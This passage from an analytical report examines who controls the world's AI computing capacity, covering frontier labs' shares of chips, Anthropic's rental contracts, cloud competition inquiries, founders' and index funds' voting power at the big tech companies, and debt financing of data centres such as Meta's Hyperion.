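|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Two quarters | 51% | 48% |
| 16 million | One quarter | 38% | 40% |
| 20 million | None | 31% | 36% |

With consistent assumptions, the range narrows from 31–51 per cent to 36–48 per cent. Errors in the five estimates add more uncertainty. If they are independent, the combined total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33 to 47 per cent of 16 million. The five best-equipped American laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but a long installation lag combined with some underestimates could put their share above half.

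Their share rose from 29 per cent at the end of 2024 to 38 per cent a year later. Epoch AI's estimates for the same five developers add up to 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024, when about 5 million were running worldwide, allowing for a one-quarter lag.

### Where the rest goes

Epoch AI did not try to fully break down the remaining computing power. Its estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with Chinese companies' 5 per cent share of ownership, account for only some of it. The table assumes that 16 million H100e were running.

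| Use | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five laboratories | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | 0.8 million | 5% |
| Google's own products, apart from DeepMind's models | 0.7 million | 4% |
| Microsoft running OpenAI's models for its customers | up to 0.4 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 0.8 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 7.2 million | 45% |

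The last row probably includes smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), developers of image, audio, biology or robotics models, and other cloud customers. It probably also includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work, about which Epoch AI knows little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists these users but does not estimate how much computing power any of them uses.

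The best-known AI companies account for less of the demand for chips than their publicity suggests. The table doesn't show how many organisations share the 7.2 million H100e, because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. There might be thousands of small users or a few large ones.

### Two laboratories and the world's supply

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 18 per cent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with a simple calculation. Suppose their share is 20 per cent and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. They grow 33 per cent faster than the world, so after n years their share is

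20% × (4 ÷ 3)ⁿ

This gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80.

In this example, Anthropic and OpenAI could take over most of the supply without anyone else having to give up chips, because everyone else's computing power would still grow about 48-fold over five years, more than doubling each year.

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive. It rests on two years of data from OpenAI and a belief that Anthropic is growing faster, and the share passes 100 per cent in the sixth year, so the trend can't last. Once the laboratories used nearly all available computing power, they could grow only as fast as chip makers and builders added capacity. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that, even with better chips, quadrupling computing power every year from that level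 would require spending to more than double annually, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The assumptions would be hard to meet because of the electricity required. Tripling 16 million H100e every year for five years gives 3.9 billion. Running that much computing power on OpenAI's 2025 hardware would take more than 4,000 gigawatts, over three times the generating capacity of the United States. Chips five times as efficient would still need more than 800 gigawatts.

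The example may be too cautious for the near term, though. The world's AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, slower than the tripling Epoch AI assumed. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI interprets as another fourfold increase. That would give the two companies nearly 12 million H100e, or 29 to 39 per cent of the 30 to 40 million likely to be running.

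### Colossus 1 and the deals of 2026

The clearest case of a laboratory renting from a competitor came in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's original data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

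SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus 2 and described its deal with Anthropic as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The data centre, one of the world's largest for AI, changed users in a few weeks but kept the same owner. Anthropic planned to use its chips mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers.

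The companies enlarged the deal several times. By October, Anthropic expected to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). It expected to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. Neither side can cancel before initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day notice applies again, so SpaceX could have its chips back between April and June 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Musk said on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". When an unconfirmed report in November suggested that the contract would end in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

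Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, also rents from SpaceX. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's long contracts of late 2025. Part of the difference arises because the H100e rating understates a Blackwell chip's value for inference. Supply was also tight, and Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen about 30 per cent during the year.

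SpaceX doesn't disclose how many chips Anthropic gets for $3.1 billion a month. At the price Google pays, that would buy about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI forecasts that the two Colossus sites will have about 2.1 million H100e in early 2027, so Anthropic and Google would be using well over half, leaving the smaller part for SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the best available source on what a laboratory's contracts require. The table lists the largest deals with named suppliers, as Tom's Hardware summarised them.

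| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, leases of TPUs | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
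| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale, a neocloud | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach, late delivery or poor service |
| Lambda, a neocloud | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the chips. Nscale can bill only for capacity it has delivered. SpaceX's contract is the largest that Anthropic can simply end, but SpaceX can end it just as easily.

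Broadcom's place at the top is surprising because Anthropic's $21 billion order for TPUs had suggested that Anthropic would become a large owner of chips. Under the leases, it is renting again. *Anthropic Direct*, the company's plan to rely less on cloud providers, also involves leasing. Partners will provide the land, power and operations, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

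Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different periods and contracts. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted $517 billion in deals signed since October 2025. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), those deals covered 14.8 gigawatts, ten times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware totaled the deals named in the October prospectus at between $782 billion and $807 billion. By 10 November, Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

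Roughly a quarter of that total, about $214 billion, is not certain to be spent, because it depends on suppliers' financing, sites or approvals, or falls under contracts that one side can end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated the figure from the amended filing of 2 November. The rest is firm, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that this mismatch could squeeze Anthropic's profits if demand slows.

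Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs more growth or more money from investors just to cover the next year's bills. Demand has so far grown so fast that its long-term contracts could not meet it, and in the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing power, which costs more per unit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links these purchases to the company's return to an operating loss.

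### Landlords who are also investors

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Critics call such arrangements circular because the investor's money comes back as rent. That description only partly fits, because Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are five times what Google has invested so far, and its payments to Amazon are six times Amazon's investment. Most of the rent therefore has to come from customers or other investors.

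Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude through their cloud services. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. All three build or sell competing models, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products. Their stakes in Anthropic carry little formal voting power, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the shares held mainly by strategic business partners have no votes.

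AI developers have become less tied to a single cloud provider as their contracts have grown. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for several years after its first investment in 2019. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, which it gave up in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft then held about 27 per cent of OpenAI. OpenAI has since rented from Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia and offers Claude on all three big clouds, although Amazon was still its most important cloud partner in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

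The arrangement determines who can move chips from one job to another. Under an ordinary rental contract, the laboratory decides. Anthropic, for example, manages its rented capacity as one pool for training, research and customers. When a cloud company runs a laboratory's model in its own service, the laboratory may be unable to switch those chips to research. Managers at Google and Meta can reassign chips without breaking a contract, unless they have promised the capacity to outside customers. Google has made many such promises, including to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own laboratory, DeepMind.

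An owner's power to take chips back therefore varies widely. SpaceX can do it with three months' notice from early 2027. Google and Amazon have sold Anthropic capacity into the 2030s and can't easily withdraw it while Anthropic pays. However, a cloud company could own every chip a laboratory uses without having any say over its AI models.

### Cloud revenue and the competition inquiries

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also dominate the wider cloud market, which includes ordinary servers, storage and databases. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon received 29 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. The order is reversed for AI chips, where Google was first of the three and Amazon third. Google uses about half of its AI capacity itself, which earns no cloud revenue, and Amazon has a large business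 in older kinds of computing.

Google has probably gained market share since then. Its cloud revenue grew 82 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, while Synergy put the whole market's growth at 55 per cent in the third. If those rates are typical of the year, Google's share would now be about 15 per cent. This estimate is rough because Google's figure includes office software and the two rates come from different quarters.

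In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its cloud inquiry, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching, and Microsoft's licensing terms made its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider in early 2026 whether to investigate if Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA impose rules of conduct on them.

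Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission used compulsory information requests to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published in January 2025, reported that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The AI laboratories had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

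FTC staff said the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of changing provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. Their report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes what its cloud partners can see, which supports the concern about information. The evidence on switching is mixed. Both laboratories now use several providers, but Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon would make it very expensive to leave either one.

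The CMA also examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers, and none led to a full investigation. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal fell below the size thresholds for a review. It made the Amazon decision in September 2024, when Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, less than a quarter of what it had invested by October 2026.

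## Shareholders and who votes the shares

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded. If their shareholders decide what the companies do, stock-market investors indirectly control most of the world's AI chips. Whether they do depends largely on who has the votes, and at some of these companies the people with the most votes own only a small part of the stock.

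### How shareholders influence a company

A shareholder of an American company can't order it to buy a chip or switch one off. Company law leaves such decisions to the directors, who hire the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, usually every year. Someone with more than half the votes can replace the whole board, while a smaller shareholder needs allies. A director who loses an election may still stay on the board. Alphabet, for example, expects a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign, but the board can refuse the resignation, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Shareholders can also put proposals on the ballot, but most are requests that a board may ignore.

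Shareholders who dislike a company's plans can sell their shares. The sale takes no money out of the company, but if enough investors sell, the share price falls. The company then raises less money from each new share it issues and has to give its staff more shares to provide the same pay. Index funds can't threaten to sell a single company's shares, because they must hold every company in a stock index, in proportion to its size, for as long as it stays in the index.

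Executives' pay gives them a direct interest in the share price. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, received the maximum payout of one award because Alphabet's shares returned 204 per cent between 2023 and 2025, a higher return than at over 90 per cent of the hundred large companies used for comparison. The payout was 1.35 million shares, worth $423 million at the end of 2025. Amazon's executives receive most of their pay in shares over five years or more, and the company sets the size of the awards on the assumption that the share price will rise every year (Amazon, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 from Meta and no share awards, but his shares in the company were worth about $226 billion at the end of 2025.

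### Votes at the five companies

The table shows the percentage of votes held by each company's founders and by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds.

| Company | Founders | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.7% (Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3%) | 2.5% | 3.5% | under 2.1% | 39–41% |
| Meta | 60.8% (Mark Zuckerberg) | 2.8% | 3.3% | under 2.0% | 31–33% |
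| Amazon | 8.8% (Jeff Bezos) | 5.9% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% |
| Microsoft | about 1% (Bill Gates) | about 7% | about 9% | about 4% | about 79% |
| Oracle | 37.2% (Larry Ellison) | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 50% |

The founders' figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon come from the companies' 2026 proxy statements, but the fund managers' figures are older. BlackRock's figures for these three companies come from filings of February 2024. Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and now reports its holdings through separate subsidiaries, so Meta (2026) and Alphabet left it out of their tables of large shareholders and gave its older total in a footnote. Its absence from those tables does not show that it sold its shares. At Oracle, Boardroom Alpha lists two Vanguard subsidiaries, with 3.7 and 1.9 per cent.

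Companies have to list only holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of shares, so State Street's absence from the Alphabet and Meta tables limits the share of votes it could have. Its Amazon figure is calculated from the value of its stake, which the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon* put at $104 billion in May 2026. For Oracle, Simply Wall St gives the stakes of Ellison and BlackRock, and Equibles gives State Street's. The Microsoft row is the least precise because it uses rounded figures from filings up to 2025. It may also omit a large individual shareholder, since Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive, held about 4 per cent when he left the board in 2014 and has not had to report a stake since.

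Dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others, explain the founders' majorities at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class B shares have ten and its Class C shares have none. With 5,824 million Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares, the Class B holders' share of the votes is

(10 × 836) ÷ (5,824 + 10 × 836) = 59%

Class B shares make up only 7 per cent of Alphabet's stock. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.5 per cent of Meta's stock but has 60.8 per cent of the votes. Companies defend this unequal voting structure as a way for founders to pursue a long-term vision, while critics argue that it makes founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026).

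Ellison has less than half of Oracle's votes but would be hard to outvote. If 90 per cent of the votes were cast in an election, he would need only about 15 per cent of the other votes cast to win. At Amazon and Microsoft, no shareholder has close to enough votes to win a contested vote alone.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the data centres that xAI built, has the same kind of share structure. On 3 June 2026 it set a price of $135 a share, ahead of a Nasdaq listing planned for later that month. Before the offering, Elon Musk held 12.3 per cent of the Class A shares and 93.6 per cent of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each (investingLive, 2026). This gave him 85.1 per cent of the votes with about half of the stock. *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) put his share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4 per cent.

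Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Musk owns nearly all the Class B shares, so no one can remove him from either post without his consent.

The offering also shows how index funds come to own companies. In May, Nasdaq changed its rules so that the largest new companies could join its Nasdaq 100 index after 15 trading days instead of months. It also dropped a requirement that the public hold at least 10 per cent of a company's shares, and SpaceX planned to sell barely 4 per cent. Roytburg noted that funds tracking the index would have to buy SpaceX shares at any price. Their managers would become large shareholders without having judged the company a good investment and with almost no say over its board.

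### How much computing power founders control

The voting figures can be combined with each company's share of AI chips at the end of 2025. The table treats Page and Brin as one group, but neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed.

| Who has the votes | Companies | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with a majority | Google, Meta, xAI | 7.8 million | 39% |
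| A founder with a large minority | Oracle | 1.05 million | 5% |
| No dominant shareholder | Microsoft, Amazon | 5.9 million | 30% |
| Not classified | Chinese companies, CoreWeave, all others | 5.25 million | 26% |

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk together have voting control of companies that own 39 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta account for 36 percentage points of this, just over half of the five largest owners' combined share. Measured by inference capacity, their share would be nearer 31 per cent, though that estimate undercounts Google's newest chips.

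Outside shareholders could outvote management at Microsoft and Amazon if enough of them agreed, and in theory at Oracle. These three companies own about 35 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Another 39 per cent belongs to companies where outside shareholders can protest or sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

The founders are shareholders, so shareholders literally control these chips. But a founder like Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and has held a majority of its votes since before it went public, is a different kind of owner from the investors that critics of financial markets usually mean.

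The three fund managers have a much smaller share. Multiplying their share of the votes at each of the five companies by that company's share of the world's chips, and adding up the results, gives about 9 per cent. Using their share of the stock instead gives 12 or 13 per cent.

### The network of corporate control

*The Network of Global Corporate Control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011), a physics-style network analysis, is a well-known source of the argument that a small group of financial firms controls most large companies. It began with a 2007 database of about 37 million companies and investors, identified 43,060 transnational corporations, and traced ownership links upwards and downwards from each one. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and people and a million links.

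They then calculated how much control each member had, both directly and through other companies. In simplified form, the control of shareholder i is

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (vⱼ + cⱼ)

Here Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of company j that shareholder i controls, vⱼ is company j's size, measured by its revenue, and cⱼ is the control that company j has over others. If a fund controls 10 per cent of a bank with revenue of $50 billion, and the bank controls other companies with revenue of $100 billion, the fund's control is 10 per cent of $150 billion, or $15 billion. The researchers corrected for loops, in which companies own parts of each other, because the same control would otherwise be counted repeatedly.

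Just 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over all the corporations' value. A core of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial, had almost 40 per cent of the control and owned nearly all of one another. The leading shareholders had about ten times as much control as would be expected from their wealth.

The result depends on the rule used to convert a stake into control. The researchers tried three. One gives a 10 per cent shareholder 10 per cent of the control, another gives a majority shareholder all of it, and a third weights each stake by its square, which shifts control from small shareholders to larger ones. All three produced high concentration, but they can give very different results for a single company. Under the squared rule, if Amazon's smaller holders are ignored, Bezos has about 44 per cent of the control, Vanguard 29, BlackRock 20 and State Street 7. Together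 these four have about a quarter of Amazon's votes. The investors with the other three-quarters could outvote them, but this calculation gives those investors no control.

The calculation measures the control that shareholders could exercise, and the researchers acknowledged that financial firms may not use their stakes to control companies. Firms in the same ownership network don't necessarily coordinate. Lehman Brothers was among the top 50 holders of control in the 2007 data and went bankrupt the next year. Barclays ranked first, probably because of a fund management business that it sold to BlackRock in 2009. The sale moved a great deal of calculated control to BlackRock, although the business went on managing much the same funds for the same clients.

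### The three big index managers

Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo (2017), in *Hidden Power of the Big Three?*, combined the stakes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in listed American companies. Together, the three were the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies and about 40 per cent of all listed American companies.

Treating the three managers as one shareholder makes sense only if they behave alike, so the researchers also examined voting records. Each manager decided centrally how to vote, and its funds almost always voted the same way. The managers supported management in more than 90 per cent of votes. The researchers argued that the managers could still influence companies in private meetings, and that executives might anticipate what such large, permanent shareholders wanted.

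At the companies that own the chips, the method's results depend on whether stock or votes are counted. The three managers together own 18 per cent of Alphabet's stock, according to Simply Wall St, more than Page and Brin. They also own more of Meta than Zuckerberg does. They are the largest shareholder by stock at all five companies except Oracle, but the largest by votes only at Amazon and Microsoft. Few S&P 500 companies had dual-class shares, so the difference hardly mattered to a study of the whole index, but it matters a lot for AI chips.

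The managers also hold the shares for savers and pension funds, who take the gains and losses, while the managers earn fees on the total they look after. BlackRock reported that it could itself vote about 90 per cent of the Amazon shares it managed. Vanguard reported sole voting power over none of its Amazon shares because the votes formally belong to its funds, although Vanguard's staff have cast most of them. This weakens the idea that the managers own the companies, but they still have power when they decide how to vote the shares.

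Private influence is harder to measure. Amazon's directors and staff have spoken with 66 of its 100 largest outside shareholders since the start of 2025, and its lead independent director met investors who held more than 22 per cent of the stock. Most of them preferred to discuss business strategy, performance or environmental and social matters rather than executive pay. Fichtner and colleagues described this kind of channel, but Amazon does not disclose whether any investor asked it to change its spending on AI, or whether it complied.

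### Votes on AI in 2026

Shareholders voted on several AI proposals at the spring 2026 annual meetings. The last column of the table gives estimated results excluding Class B shares at Alphabet and Zuckerberg's shares at Meta.

| Company | Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without founders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
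| Alphabet | Written duty for a board committee to oversee AI | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | about 33% |
| Meta | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | about 20% |
| Meta | End to dual-class shares | 26.5% | about 85% |

The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from regulatory filings. It assumes all Class B shares voted with the board. Directors and executives own 92 per cent of them. If the owners of the other 8 per cent had all supported one vote per share, support among Class A shareholders would still have been about 80 per cent.

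The Meta estimates are based on the results in *Meta AGM Results* and the 92 per cent turnout that Meta (2026) reported. They assume that brokers held about 250 million shares whose owners gave no voting instructions. The estimate of 85 per cent against dual-class shares is close to the 84 per cent support for a similar proposal in 2024, according to the proposal's backers in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

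Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted equal voting rights, but the founders' votes defeated the change. The founders' votes did not decide the AI proposals in the table, because outside shareholders would have rejected every one on their own. Outside shareholders were willing to oppose the board on some subjects, and an estimated majority of those at Alphabet voted against its executive pay.

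The totals also give some idea of how the big fund managers voted at Alphabet. BlackRock could vote about 321 million shares according to its latest filing, and Vanguard's funds had nearly 500 million. If all the Class B shares opposed the proposal for equal votes, only about 145 million of the votes against it came from other shares, so most of the two managers' votes must have gone against the board. The water proposal received only 185 million votes in favour, so most of their votes must have gone with the board on that one. These managers therefore sometimes oppose management, but their opposition on equal votes did not change the result.

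The large asset managers seldom vote against management on social or environmental questions. By their own accounts, BlackRock supported about 4 per cent of shareholder proposals on these questions in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard's American funds supported none. Fichtner and colleagues could reply that asset managers with private access to directors have less need to vote against them. That is possible, but it would make their theory hard to test, because votes for and against management would both count as evidence of power.

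Amazon's shareholder votes are better evidence of what investors want, because Bezos controls less than 9 per cent of them. Barchart reported that shareholders backed the board at the May meeting, although one proposal raised the strain that data centres put on power grids and another questioned the cost of Amazon's climate commitments as its AI spending rises. None of the proposals at Amazon or in the table asked shareholders to approve or limit a company's spending on chips. Investors who object to a capital budget have to persuade the directors, replace them or sell their shares.

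### Pressure through the share price

The clearest case of investors changing a founder's plans came before the AI boom. Meta's shares lost 64 per cent of their value in 2022 as its profits fell and Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality. That October, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published an open letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by a fifth and capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. About two weeks later, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. Its capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Altimeter could not outvote Zuckerberg, and Meta's falling profits gave it a reason to cut spending anyway, but the share price probably had some influence.

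Investor pressure on Meta had less effect in 2025. Its shares fell 11 per cent in one day that October, after the company raised its spending plans and reported a large tax charge. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion that year, and it planned to spend much more in 2026. Zuckerberg could go ahead despite investors' disappointment because Meta had net income of $60 billion in 2025 and still paid for much of its expansion from its own earnings.

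A company with enough cash can invest without finding new shareholders or asking existing ones for approval. Alphabet's operations brought in $165 billion in cash in 2025. It spent $91 billion on buildings and equipment, which left enough to buy back $46 billion of its own shares. It still sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds that year, and in 2026 it also sold new stock. In June, Alphabet (2026) offered $8.4 billion of depositary shares, which are tradable interests in another class of its stock.

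Selling ordinary shares barely reduced the founders' control. In the prospectus for another offering, Alphabet (2026) put Class B's share of the votes after the sale at 58.83 per cent, down from 58.93 per cent in April. The company can raise any amount by selling Class C shares without changing the split of votes. Investors can still demand a lower price for the next shares Alphabet sells, which matters more when a company's spending on chips is growing faster than its cash flow.

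## Lenders, landlords and the finance industry's own computers

Between 2022 and 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent 45 per cent of their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests, on buildings and equipment. Researchers at ICICI Bank expected the proportion to reach 90 per cent in 2026 and 104 per cent in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026). Operating cash flow is usually larger than operating profit, because accountants deduct the ageing of equipment from profit even though no cash leaves the company.

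The companies also pay dividends, buy back shares and invest in AI laboratories, so they have turned to lenders and outside investors, some of whom now own data centres. These financiers have claims that don't depend on shareholder votes. Trading firms and banks also run their own computers, as Lanier described in 2011.

### How much of the 2026 spending is borrowed

On ICICI's figures, the five companies would spend $729 billion in 2026 and generate about $810 billion of operating cash flow. They had already borrowed $220 billion by the time of the report. Nobody can tell whether borrowed money or cash flow paid for the chips, but if all the borrowed money had gone into buildings and equipment, it would have paid for 30 per cent of the $729 billion.

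The share is higher if the count includes projects whose debt sits outside the technology companies. The Federal Reserve's count also covers other borrowers, such as smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers.

| Whose debt | Borrowed in 2026 | Spending in 2026 | Debt as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies | $220 billion so far | $729 billion | 30% |
| Including off-balance-sheet projects | $315 billion | $786 billion | 40% |
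| All advanced computing | $680 billion by October | nearly $1 trillion | at most about two-thirds |

The middle row comes from *The economics of the AI boom* (Bahure). The $680 billion is the Federal Reserve's figure, and is about five times the 2023 total, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). The last percentage is too high because some of the money repays older loans or will pay for construction in later years.

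Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, expected the five companies' spending to exceed their combined cash flow in 2026, a year earlier than ICICI did, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*. Individual companies differ a lot. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). Alphabet and Oracle also spent more than they brought in. Microsoft and Meta still had cash left over, according to figures in IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026).

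Debt is also the smaller part of what the companies have promised to pay. In mid-2026, seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets, but more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started (Mint, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026). They owe some of this money to electricity suppliers and other companies outside finance. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that these commitments had grown faster than debt.

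### Hyperion, step by step

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to own it with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital (Meta, 2025). Blue Owl specialises in private credit, lending directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Its funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent. The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections.

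Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta put in land and unfinished buildings and took about $3 billion in cash out. Meta did not give a value for the land and buildings, but the 80/20 split implies about $4.75 billion:

($4.75 billion − $3 billion) ÷ ($4.75 billion + $7 billion − $3 billion) = 20%

Meta's stake would then have been worth $1.75 billion. Meta (2026) valued it at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, which is close.

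Most of the money came from lenders. Beignet Investor LLC, a special purpose vehicle, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds, which S&P rated A+ (S&P Global Ratings, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds (Fortune, *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new*, 2025). The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unofficial compilation.

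In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that debt covers about 90 per cent of the project's value, and he puts Blue Owl's payment for its stake at only $2.5 billion. That figure and Meta's $7 billion could both be right, because Meta said that part of Blue Owl's capital would be borrowed. The bonds also exceed Blue Owl's 80 per cent share of the building costs ($21.6 billion), probably because interest at 6.58 per cent comes to about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

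Meta has leased the whole campus, starting in 2029. The initial leases last four years and commit it to $12.3 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. It can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Meta also manages the construction and the property.

The venture's $27 billion budget does not list servers or AI chips, which cost more than the buildings. *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23, estimates that a one-gigawatt site holds $35 billion to $42 billion of Nvidia chips. The venture's campus is about two gigawatts, so filling it would take $70 billion to $84 billion of chips. If Meta paid for all of them, Blue Owl's funds would own about a fifth of the combined value of the chips and buildings, and Meta would decide how to use the chips.

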